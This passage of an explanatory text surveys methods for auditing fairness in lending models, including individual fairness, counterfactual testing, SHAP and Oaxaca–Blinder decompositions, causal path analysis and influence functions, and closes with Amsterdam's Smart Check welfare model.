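Comparing similar people has a firmer basis in individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined as treating similar individuals similarly. In lending, the condition for any two applicants x and y would be:

|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The distance d(x, y) measures how different applicants x and y are for the purpose of the loan. If the distance is 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A strict cut-off breaks this rule for applicants just above and just below it, so a lender would have to decide close cases partly by lottery.

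Choosing the distance d is difficult. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants with a year's experience, one with a bachelor's degree and one with a master's. A third applicant might have a bachelor's degree and four years' experience. The first applicant is closer to the second if a master's degree counts as much as two years of work, but closer to the third if it counts as much as four. Chakraborty and colleagues' method also needs a distance to find neighbours, although they call it "metric-free", and they gave every feature equal weight.

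Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, writes that individual fairness has not been adopted in practice because it needs a measure of how similar people are. She proposes learning this measure from a person's judgements about who is similar. That person must know the field and be free of explicit bias, so the difficulty shifts to choosing the right person.

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) matches whole groups instead of searching around one person. It pairs each woman with a man, rather than changing the sex in her record, so that the total distance across all pairs is as small as possible. It then runs the model on both. In an artificial hiring dataset, the women who did better than their matches had much longer hair than the women who did worse. This suggested that the model treated some women differently from others, which wouldn't show up in a comparison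 of men and women. But the women who did worse also had much less work experience than their matches. The best available match may not be a similar person, so the researchers treat the results as a starting point for investigation.

Even a close match may be the wrong comparison. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) imagine a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a bank balance of 7,048 whose loan application is rejected. An ordinary test compares women and men whose finances are close to hers. But if being a woman lowered her salary, this comparison misses part of her disadvantage. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead use a causal model to estimate that, as a man, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare women whose finances are close to hers with men whose finances are close to those estimates.

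Alvarez and Ruggieri's test builds on *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which requires a model to make the same decision for a person and their counterpart, an estimate of that person with a different protected attribute, such as sex. Their test compares a group of people similar to the person with a group similar to the counterpart, which allows a confidence interval. It found more cases of possible discrimination than the ordinary test, including some in which the person and the counterpart got the same decision. The extra cases depend on the causal model, which the researchers describe as an agreed view that may not be correct. These cases also include the effect of unequal pay, so a lender that treats applicants with equal salaries equally can still fail the test.

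### Explanations that apply to only one group

Sonna and Grastien use logic instead of distances to look for proxies. In their method, a formal explanation is a minimal set of a person's feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other values are. A decision fails the flip test exactly when every such explanation includes the protected attribute.

The method catches proxies by adding facts about which combinations of features occur in real people. In a simplified version of a German credit dataset, none of the single women borrowed to buy a car. One example is a male applicant, Yahya, whom the model rates as a good risk. The explanation for his rating consists of his age, his savings, the short length of his loan, the car and his being single. It doesn't mention sex, so he passes the flip test, but the method flags a proxy because the explanation can apply only to men among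 real applicants.

It then checks whether the proxy is unjustified by looking for an equivalent explanation for women. Women who are not single but have the same age group, savings type and loan length also get a good rating, so Sonna and Grastien judge Yahya's decision fair. Their judgment depends on assuming that a single man buying a car and a woman who isn't single are equally creditworthy, which the data don't establish. The sample may also lack single women buying cars only by chance. The model was a one-layer neural network with ten yes-or-no features, so the examples show how the method works but not how well it would work on a lender's model.

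### Bias probes

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, designed a test that shows where a gap is largest without revealing individual decisions. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns only the difference between the two decisions. The difference is 1 if the model approves only the person from Group A, −1 if it approves only the person from Group B, and 0 otherwise. With random pairs from the loan table, the difference is 1 about 31% of the time and −1 about 19%. The average difference is 0.12, which equals the gap in selection rates and stays the same however the auditor pairs people.

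A feature-wise bias probe computes this average only over pairs with particular values of one feature. If the average is 0.3 when both applicants have low incomes and zero when both have high incomes, the gap is concentrated among poorer applicants. Ajarra and Basu warn against interpreting the probes as causal effects. Poorer applicants in Group B might also have more debt, and the income probe would show the same pattern if debt were the reason for the gap.

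The researchers trained models on the COMPAS data and found a larger racial gap among people with several earlier arrests. With a linear model, their estimate of the overall gap was off by 0.00002, about half the error of an earlier method. They also simulated a company that gives false answers to hide a gap. To counter this, they submit several similar pairs and use the most common answer. When up to 40% of answers could be false, the error, averaged over five runs, rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. This defence assumes that the model treats similar pairs alike, so it works less well where decisions change sharply between similar applicants.

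## Dividing the gap between groups among features and causal paths

Flip tests and comparisons of similar people show how a model treats particular applicants. An analyst can study where a gap between groups comes from by dividing the gap among the model's features or among the causal paths from group membership to the decision.

### Averaging SHAP values by group

SHAP values add up to the applicant's score minus the average score, which is the same for everyone and so drops out when an analyst compares two groups:

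gap in average scores = Σ_i (average φ_i in Group A − average φ_i in Group B)

In the neighbourhood example, applicants with z = 1 have an attribution of +0.9 and applicants with z = 0 have −1.1. The average attribution is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.5 in Group A and 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 1.1 = −0.5 in Group B. The whole gap of 1.0 is therefore attributed to neighbourhood.

This result shows which input accounts for the gap, but not why. People in some neighbourhoods may actually repay less often, or the model may have learned the pattern from faulty labels. The division also depends on the version of SHAP. If the lender adds group membership as an input that the model ignores, conditional SHAP assigns 0.5 of the gap to group and 0.5 to neighbourhood.

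*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of SHAP's documentation, tests the method on 10,000 simulated borrowers. Men and women have the same true risk of default, so any gap in predicted risk comes from errors the simulation adds to the women's records.

| Error in the women's records | Feature with most of the gap |
|---|---|
| Incomes too low | Reported income |
| Too few late payments | Late payments |
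| Too few defaults | None (no gap) |
| Too few defaults, with a shop's purchase score added as a feature | Purchase score |

In the first row, the attributions would look the same if women really earned less, but the repairs would be different. In the last row, the error is in the labels, but the gap is attributed to the purchase score. That score differs between men and women, so the model uses it to reproduce the error in the labels. In the third row, the model has no such feature, so it can't reproduce the error and no gap appears.

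The SHAP documentation suggests adding sex as an input to separate faulty labels from faulty features. In a simulation with both too few recorded defaults and incomplete job histories for women, the part of the gap attributed to the purchase score moved to sex, while the part attributed to job history stayed there. This diagnosis relies on knowing that men and women have the same true risk. With real data, a gap that moves to sex may reflect a real difference in risk or a missing feature. For example, when Coots and colleagues added race and sex to their loan model, its risk estimates became more accurate.

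### The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Social scientists were dividing gaps between groups long before SHAP. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder developed versions for wage gaps in 1973. The analyst fits a separate linear regression for each group, with intercept α and coefficients β, and then splits the difference in average outcomes:

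Ȳ_A − Ȳ_B = Σ_k β_Ak(x̄_Ak − x̄_Bk) + [α_A − α_B + Σ_k (β_Ak − β_Bk)x̄_Bk]

The first sum is the "explained" part, which comes from differences in the groups' average features. The part in square brackets is "unexplained" and comes from differences in how the same features translate into outcomes.

Suppose loan officers offer members of Group A $2,000 plus 30% of their income, and members of Group B $2,000 plus 20%. Average incomes are $50,000 and $40,000, so the average offers are $17,000 and $10,000. If an analyst values the income difference at Group A's rate, the explained part of the $7,000 gap is 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000, and the unexplained part is 0.1 × $40,000 = $4,000. At Group B's rate, the parts are $2,000 and $5,000. Both choices are valid, so the analyst should report which one they used.

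The unexplained part, which people often treat as a measure of discrimination, also includes the effect of any relevant feature that the analyst left out. The explained part can include earlier discrimination that lowered Group B's incomes.

If one linear model scores both groups, α and β are the same for both, so the unexplained part of the gap in scores is zero. For each feature, the explained part equals the gap between the groups' average interventional SHAP values. For the neighbourhood lender, the explained part is 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.0. Averaging SHAP values by group extends this part of the older method to nonlinear models.

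### Guessing the group from the explanations

Two biases can cancel out in a model's scores. Suppose a lender's model gives one point for a long job history and one for a high purchase score. The two groups are the same size and have equally long job histories, but incomplete records show a long history for 70% of Group A and only 30% of Group B. The point for a high purchase score comes from a label error. The lender failed to record some of Group B's defaults, and the model linked the missing defaults to high purchase scores, which 30% of Group A and 70% of Group B have. Within each group, the two features are unrelated.

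In both groups, 21% of applicants score 2, 58% score 1 and 21% score 0, so the lender approves equal shares of each group whatever threshold it sets. In the SHAP values, however, job history contributes a gap of 0.4 in favour of Group A, and the purchase score cancels it with a gap of 0.4 in favour of Group B. Members of Group B with incomplete job records and low purchase scores still lose a point for job history and gain nothing from the purchase score.

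The Equal Treatment Inspector, from Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, looks for such differences in four steps:

1. Fit the lender's model on one part of the data, unless it already exists.
2. Calculate SHAP values for people in a second part, leaving out any value for the protected attribute.
3. Train another model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from those values.
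4. Test the inspector on a third part of the data.

The result is an AUC, the probability that the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the example above, the best possible inspector has an AUC of 0.78, because 84% of applicants who have the point for job history but not the one for purchases belong to Group A. An inspector given only the scores would have an AUC of 0.5.

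Mougan and colleagues tried the method on US census data. For models that predict income, the inspector's AUC ranged from 0.598 to 0.795 across pairs of racial groups, compared with 0.501 when the researchers assigned people to groups at random. The table below compares inspectors that used SHAP values with inspectors that used only the model's predictions.

| Prediction and groups | AUC from SHAP values | AUC from predictions |
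|---|---|---|
| Income, Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income, Black and Mixed | 0.603 | 0.523 |
| Long commute, Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address a year ago, Black and Mixed | 0.602 | 0.503 |

In the last two rows, the predictions barely differ between the groups, but the explanations differ more. In simulated data, the inspector also correctly stayed near 0.5 when a feature differed between groups but was unrelated to the outcome, while an inspector trained on the raw features raised a false alarm.

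A low AUC may only mean that the inspector is weak. For one income model, the AUC was 0.634 with a decision tree as the inspector and 0.821 with a logistic regression.

A high AUC does not prove bias either. Mougan and colleagues prove that if SHAP values are unrelated to group, the predictions are too. So any gap in predictions between groups, even one due to real differences in repayment, makes the model fail the test. For example, a lender's model that scores people only on income fails if one group earns more. Even the cancelling pattern can be harmless, for example if one group has longer job histories, the other has larger savings, and both features predict repayment.

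Mougan and colleagues use blind review of scientific papers as an example of equal treatment, but reviewers who judged only quality would fail the test if papers from one country were better on average. An inspector that beats chance shows only that the attributions differ between groups, which can happen when the model applies one rule to groups with different features. Ferrara, one of the inspector's designers, goes further in his thesis, writing that such a result proves that the model treats groups differently.

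### A feature's capacity to act as a proxy

Before any model uses a feature, auditors can also ask how much it reveals about group membership. Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (November 2026) proposes a test for this. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

A feature's proxy capacity is the largest share of group members found at any of its values, or in any range of values if it is numeric. The test flags the feature if this share reaches a threshold:

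T = ks / (1 − s + ks)

Here s is the group's share of the population, and k is how many times as common a value must be among members as among everyone else. With k = 19, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half of the population and 0.37 for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would require far stronger evidence for the smaller group.

In the Adult census data, nearly everyone recorded as "husband" is male and nearly every "wife" is female. The test flagged both values as proxies for sex, along with work in private households, where 94% of workers are women. It also flagged several countries of birth as proxies for race.

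Measures of average association can miss a group that is concentrated in one part of a feature's range. In a simulation, Sharma placed a group mostly in the middle of the range. The group made up 20% of people overall but 86% of those in one tenth of the range, yet the correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02.

Proxy capacity does not show whether a model uses a feature or whether the feature contributes to a gap. In the neighbourhood example, 78% of applicants with z = 0 belong to Group B, and z = 0 is 3.5 times as common in Group B as in Group A. With k = 19, neighbourhood passes the test even though it accounts for the entire gap, but with k = 3 the threshold falls to 0.75 and the test flags it. Sharma leaves the choice of k to the organisation, so a lender could set k high enough for a feature it wants to keep to pass.

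The test also examines one feature at a time, although several features together may reveal a person's group. It is unreliable if the auditor guesses race from addresses and then tests neighbourhood, because errors in the guesses depend on the feature being tested.

Instead of removing a flagged feature, Sharma trains a second model to adjust the feature's values. In census data from California, people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to belong to the category "some other race", so the test flagged education with k = 3. Removing education lowered an income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One set of adjusted versions kept 51% to 89% of the benefit of including education and cut its proxy capacity from 0.29 to between 0.14 and 0.24. Versions that removed more information about race generally kept less of the benefit.

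### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

The methods so far divide a gap without any assumption about why the groups' features differ. Causal decomposition starts from such an assumption. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, sort the variables other than group and outcome into two types:

- Mediators are variables that group membership may influence, such as education.
- Confounders are variables that are related to group membership but not caused by it.

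The analysis of COMPAS treats earlier offences and the degree of the charge as mediators between race and the prediction, and age and sex as confounders.

Zhang and Bareinboim showed in 2018 how to split a gap along these lines. Let R(g, m | h) be the approval rate that members of group h would have if the lender treated them as members of g, and their mediators took the values they would have had as members of m. Then:

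direct part = R(A, B | B) − R(B, B | B)

indirect part = R(A, A | B) − R(A, B | B)

spurious part = R(A, A | A) − R(A, A | B)

The direct part is the change in Group B's approval rate if the lender treated Group B's members as Group A but nothing else about them changed. The indirect part is the further change if their mediators also took the values they would have in Group A. The spurious part is the remaining difference, which is due to the confounders. The three parts add up to the observed gap, R(A, A | A) − R(B, B | B).

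Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct part to disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The disparate impact doctrine also covers the other two parts. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) allows effects to remain along paths justified by business necessity and requires the effect along every other path to be zero.

A decomposition can reveal patterns that are not visible in the total gap. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) decomposed the gaps in intensive care mortality between Indigenous and other patients in Australia and between African-American and White patients in the United States. According to *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), the gaps were in opposite directions in the two countries, but the underlying mechanisms were consistent.

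### One gap divided under two causal graphs

The following table splits the 12-point gap in the loan table by an invented neighbourhood variable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood 1, approved | 455 of 700 (65%) | 248 of 400 (62%) |
| Neighbourhood 2, approved | 105 of 300 (35%) | 192 of 600 (32%) |
| All approved | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |

Suppose group membership affects where people live, for instance because landlords discriminate, so that neighbourhood is a mediator. If the lender treated Group B's members as it treats Group A's, but they stayed where they live, their approval rate would be 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.47, so the direct part is 0.47 − 0.44 = 0.03. If they also lived where they would have lived as members of Group A, the rate would be 0.56, so the indirect part is 0.56 − 0.47 = 0.09 and the spurious part is zero.

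Now suppose group membership doesn't affect where people live, and the two are related only through something in the past, such as where each group's ancestors settled. Neighbourhood is then a confounder. Treating members of Group B as members of Group A would still raise their approval rate to 0.47, but it wouldn't change their neighbourhoods. The direct part is still 0.03, but the indirect part is zero and the spurious part is 0.09.

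| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood as a mediator | 3 points | 9 points | 0 |
| Neighbourhood as a confounder | 3 points | 0 | 9 points |

Both graphs fit every count in the table, so more data of the same kind could not determine which graph is correct. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder, but in a segregated city there is good reason to treat it as a mediator.

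Even the direct part is uncertain. If unrecorded savings affect both where people live and whether the lender approves them, applicants from different groups in the same neighbourhood may have different savings. That difference could account for all 3 points, with no direct effect of group. The standard method rules this out by assuming that no such hidden variable exists.

Some causal accounts are easier to tell apart. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two models of a university, loosely based on Berkeley, that both produce a 14-point gap in admissions between men and women. In one, staff ignore sex, but women apply more often to departments that admit few people. In the other, staff ignore department and favour men. Admission rates within departments would distinguish the two models.

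Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) show how much an analyst's choices can matter with real data. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, they twice divided the gap in the Adult data between men's and women's chances of having a low income.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Family relationship, country of birth |
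| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Total gap | 19 points | 17 points |
| Main part | Direct, about 16 points | Spurious, about 17 points |

The first analysis suggests that sex has a large direct effect on income. Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second that there is "no substantial discrimination". The two analyses use different variables as well as different graphs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the graph.

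The second conclusion is also unsafe, because family relationship is a poor choice of confounder. A confounder must not be a result of sex, but whether the census records a married person as a husband or a wife depends on their sex. The method also has to compare men and women with the same family relationship, and the data contain almost no female husbands. The software fills such gaps by adding one artificial record to every count, so part of the answer comes from these records. They may also be why the total gap, which shouldn't depend on the graph, is 2 points smaller in the second analysis.

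### Whether race can be a cause

Some critics object to causal decomposition even when the analyst chooses the graph well. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that the method treats race as something that could be changed while the rest of a person stays the same. She sees race as a social position that consists partly of things causal graphs list as its effects, such as where people live and how institutions treat them. On this view, an analyst who holds all of these fixed removes the very thing whose direct effect the method is supposed to measure.

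Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu applied the argument to sex and machine learning in 2020. Drawing an arrow from sex to another feature treats the two as separate, so that either could in principle change alone. If the feature is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, the arrow misrepresents the relationship. In the loan example, segregation might be part of what it means to belong to Group B. The question of where its members would have lived as members of Group A would then have no clear answer, and the 9 points would be neither indirect nor spurious.

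In reply, the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 to study perceptions of race instead of race itself. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race, but can change the race an employer perceives by changing the name on the CV. Similarly, an auditor can change the attribute recorded in a model's input. This gives the direct part of the gap a clear meaning, but it doesn't help with the indirect part, because nobody can assign a person a different upbringing.

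The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that researchers treat race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and study those that can change. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the main difficulty remains, because researchers still need an account of race to decide which effects count as racial discrimination. For example, an employer may respond to a dialect because of what it signifies about race.

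Suk defends using counterfactual questions about group membership to learn why unfairness arises, such as how a person of high socioeconomic status would have performed if their status had been low. This question is easier to understand than one about race, since a family can gain or lose money while its members remain the same people.

A lender can look for the source of a gap without settling this dispute. Suppose the approval rates in the table come from a model that adds 30 percentage points to the chance of approval for applicants in neighbourhood 1. The lender can remove that bonus and run the model again. The gap would fall from 12 points to 3 under either graph, so neighbourhood would be a source of the disparity regardless of what race is.

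## Tracing bias to the training data

Removing the neighbourhood bonus would narrow the lender's gap, but it would not show why the model learned the bonus. The training data may have included too few borrowers from neighbourhood 2, too little information about them, or false records of their repayments. An analyst can look for the reason by splitting the model's errors into types, or by estimating how much particular training records contribute to a gap.

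### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's average error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the features would make.
- Statistical bias is the error that arises because the model's average prediction, over many possible training sets, differs from the best one.
- Variance is the error that arises because the prediction changes from one training set to another.

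The gap between two groups is then the sum of three differences:

gap in error = (noise_B − noise_A) + (bias_B − bias_A) + (variance_B − variance_A)

Suppose everyone in Group A has an 80% chance of repaying, and the lender's model predicts 0.8 for them whatever data it is trained on. Everyone in Group B has a 70% chance, but the model predicts 0.4 for them with half of the possible training sets and 0.6 with the other half. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where repayment counts as 1 and default as 0.

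| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Statistical bias | 0 | (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

To reduce the noise in Group B, the lender needs features that better predict who will repay. To reduce the statistical bias, it needs a type of model flexible enough to fit both groups. To reduce the variance, it needs more records from Group B.

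If the groups differ in noise, a lender with no new features can equalise their errors only by making its predictions for at least one group worse than the best possible. Chen and colleagues point out that most fairness corrections do this. The lottery that equalised the odds in the loan example does it by adding variance to Group A's decisions.

The split doesn't cover label bias, which Chen and colleagues leave out of their study. It measures errors against the recorded labels, so a model that accurately predicts false labels appears to have little error of any kind. The algorithm that used health costs to estimate health needs would have scored well on this measure.

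### How much more data would help

Variance is the easiest part to estimate, because an analyst can retrain the model on many samples of the data. Noise and statistical bias are harder to separate. Chen and colleagues therefore fit a curve to each group's error as the number of training records, n, grows:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the lender collects more data. The second, δ, is the noise and statistical bias that would remain with unlimited data.

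They tried this on 32,561 records from the Adult census data, using a random forest to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Sex was not an input. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. The table shows the rates for a model trained on 80% of the records, and the gaps that the fitted curves predict for unlimited data.

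| | Men | Women | Gap | Predicted gap with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 38.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 points | about 4 points |
| False positive rate | 11.1% | 3.3% | 7.8 points | about 8 points |

More records of the same kind would therefore leave most of both gaps in place. The 6-point gap is also uncertain, because the margin of error on the women's rate alone is 6.4 points. One method estimated the noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, which suggests that men's incomes are harder to predict from these features.

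To find out which features might be missing, the researchers looked for groups in which the model's error rates for men and women were unusually far apart. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the women who earned more than $50,000 but only 16% of the men. The researchers suggested that the features may predict managers' pay better for men than for women and that recording more detailed job categories could help, but they did not collect those categories to check.

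Chen and colleagues conclude that extra samples are often enough to improve fairness. Their third dataset, of book reviews, supports this better than the census data does. On the reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for books by women, and the curves suggested that more reviews of these books might eliminate the gap.

A model can also show a disparity that doesn't exist in the population. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) simulated cases in which a model produced such a disparity because it had learned a chance pattern from its training set. Testing the model on more people gives a more precise estimate of the model's disparity, which can further mislead an auditor who wants to know about the population. The auditor would need to estimate the population's disparity separately, as the paper's method does.

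### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what would happen to a model if one record were missing from its training data, without retraining it. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, apply them to fairness metrics. For a metric F and a training record z, the estimate is:

change in F ≈ (1/n) × ∇F(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The calculation has four steps:

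1. Find ∇L(z, θ), which shows how the record's loss would change with each parameter. This measures how hard the record pulls on the model.
2. Multiply it by the inverse of H, the curvature of the average loss. Where the curvature is low, a small pull moves the parameters a long way.
3. Divide by n, the number of training records, to get the estimated change in the parameters when the record is removed.
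4. Multiply by ∇F(θ), which shows how the fairness metric changes with each parameter.

Suppose a lender gives every applicant in Group B the same score, equal to the share of ten past Group B borrowers who repaid. Four repaid, so the score is 0.4. Everyone in Group A scores 0.6, so the gap F is 0.2. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1, and a defaulter's record has a pull of 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. Removing that record should raise the score by 0.4/10 = 0.04. The lender can check this by recalculating the share without it, which amounts to retraining the model.

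| Defaulters removed | Score from adding up the estimates | Score after retraining | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 | −0.20 |

The estimate is good for one record but poor for five. It predicts that removing five defaulters would close the gap, but Group B would end up 20 points ahead. Each removal makes the remaining records count for more, which a simple sum doesn't take into account. Pradhan and colleagues also use a second-order formula that allows for how records in a group affect one another. In this example, it divides by the five remaining records instead of the original ten and gives exactly 0.80.

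The estimates also can't show which records are wrong. Suppose three of the six defaulters had really repaid. All six records have the same influence, so the calculation can't distinguish the three false ones. Even if the lender identified them by other means, removing them would raise the score only to 0.57, while correcting their labels would raise it to the true figure of 0.7.

### From single records to groups of records

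A list of influential records is hard to interpret, and errors in data often affect a whole category of people. Gopher, the system that Pradhan and colleagues built, searches for categories that it can describe in a few conditions, such as "female and aged 45 or over". It scores each category by:

responsibility = (gap before removal − gap after removal) / gap before removal

Gopher starts with single conditions and drops any that cover less than a set share of the data, such as 5%. It then combines conditions, keeping a combination only if its estimated effect is larger than either part's. Finally, it divides each category's responsibility by its share of the data, ranks the categories by the result and skips any that overlap heavily with ones already on the list.

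In one experiment, the researchers split 1,000 German credit records into training and test data. A logistic regression fitted to the training data favoured older applicants. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training records. When the researchers removed these records and retrained the model, the gap in selection rates between older and younger applicants fell by 55.2%.

This shows that the records contributed to the gap, but not that anything was wrong with them. Most of the older people in the flagged categories were labeled good credit risks, and those labels may have been correct. Gopher can also suggest changing records instead of removing them. Here it suggested changing the older women's records to describe men under 45, which reduced the gap by 42.0%. That change replaces facts about real people with invented ones, so it doesn't correct the data.

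Records of police stops in New York City show the same difficulty. The model predicted whether officers would frisk a person they had stopped. Gopher's top categories consisted of people from the disadvantaged racial group whom officers had frisked and people from the advantaged group whom they had not. The records may accurately describe what the officers did. If the officers discriminated, deleting some of their decisions narrows the model's gap but doesn't reveal whom an unbiased officer would have frisked.

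### Where the estimates fail

The influence formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. This is true of ordinary logistic regression but generally not of neural networks. On the Adult data, Pradhan and colleagues used a network with one layer of only ten nodes, and even the second-order formula greatly underestimated the effect of removing groups of records. They cite earlier research that found the same problem in other networks.

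Gopher's ranking for this network also left out the most important category, married people. The Adult data give household income for married people, and most of the married people in the data are men, so men look like high earners. Removing all married people, about 47% of the records, eliminated almost all of the gap between men and women. Removing each of the three categories that Gopher listed reduced the gap by 12%, 11% and 6%, respectively.

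Pradhan and colleagues attribute the low score for married people to the category's large size. But dividing the reduction of nearly 100% by that size, 47%, gives a score of about 2.1, which is higher than the best score on the list, 11.01/6.27 = 1.8. A likelier reason is that Gopher ranks categories by their estimated effects, and the estimates for this network were far too low.

Retraining the model without the suspect records is therefore the real test, and the researchers use it to judge their own estimates. Retraining is slow, however, and for small removals from the German data, influence functions were up to 10,000 times as fast. An analyst can use the estimates to choose a shortlist, then retrain without each item in turn. Because retraining can change a model by chance, the analyst should repeat it several times and compare the results with those from removing the same number of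 records at random. The analyst should also check the model's accuracy, because a lender could close any gap between groups by discarding all its data and guessing.

Research on data attribution, which estimates how training data affect a model, has since addressed some of these problems. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of records to the usual sum. In the example with ten borrowers, removing one defaulter raises the score by 0.044 and removing two raises it by 0.1, so the pair has an extra effect of 0.011. The new method substantially outperformed earlier influence-based methods, but the work is about data attribution in general, not fairness.

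*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) starts from a decision about one person and generates altered training sets to show how biased labels could have affected it. If the lender in the example approved scores above 0.5, changing two labels from default to repayment would be enough to get Group B's applicants approved. A rejected applicant would then have good reason to ask how reliable the labels are. Like influence functions, though, the method shows what effect label errors would have, and someone still has to check whether there were any.

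### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to remove a bias from a welfare model by changing the model's training data, and then tested the result on real people. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom, studied the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals.

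Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can see how it reaches a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

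Lighthouse Reports describes two weaknesses in the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. The label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, and more than half of the training cases had it, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

The city first tested the model in May 2022 on about a year of earlier applications. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The following figures compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model.

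| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, to spread needless investigations evenly. By the measure in the last row, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The two measures can disagree because the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating.

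Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias, so the model had not simply copied their pattern of mistakes.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Among cases labeled worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. A common method weights each combination of nationality and label by the number of records expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. If 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were labeled worth investigating, the weights for those cases would be 50/40 = 1.25 and 50/60 = 0.83. Both groups would then have a weighted rate of 50%.

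Reweighting doesn't require knowing why the groups differ. If investigators had wrongly labelled some non-Western applicants, reweighting would reduce the weight of the false labels no more than that of the true ones.

In the city's tests, the correction made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap grew between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June–August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register gives April–July.

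The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city stopped the pilot in late November 2023. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy contract.

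The city never established why the bias reversed. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing but did not get them. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people. A model trained on data in which most cases deserve investigation tends to give ordinary applicants high scores. But the low threshold alone doesn't explain why the errors moved from one group to the other.

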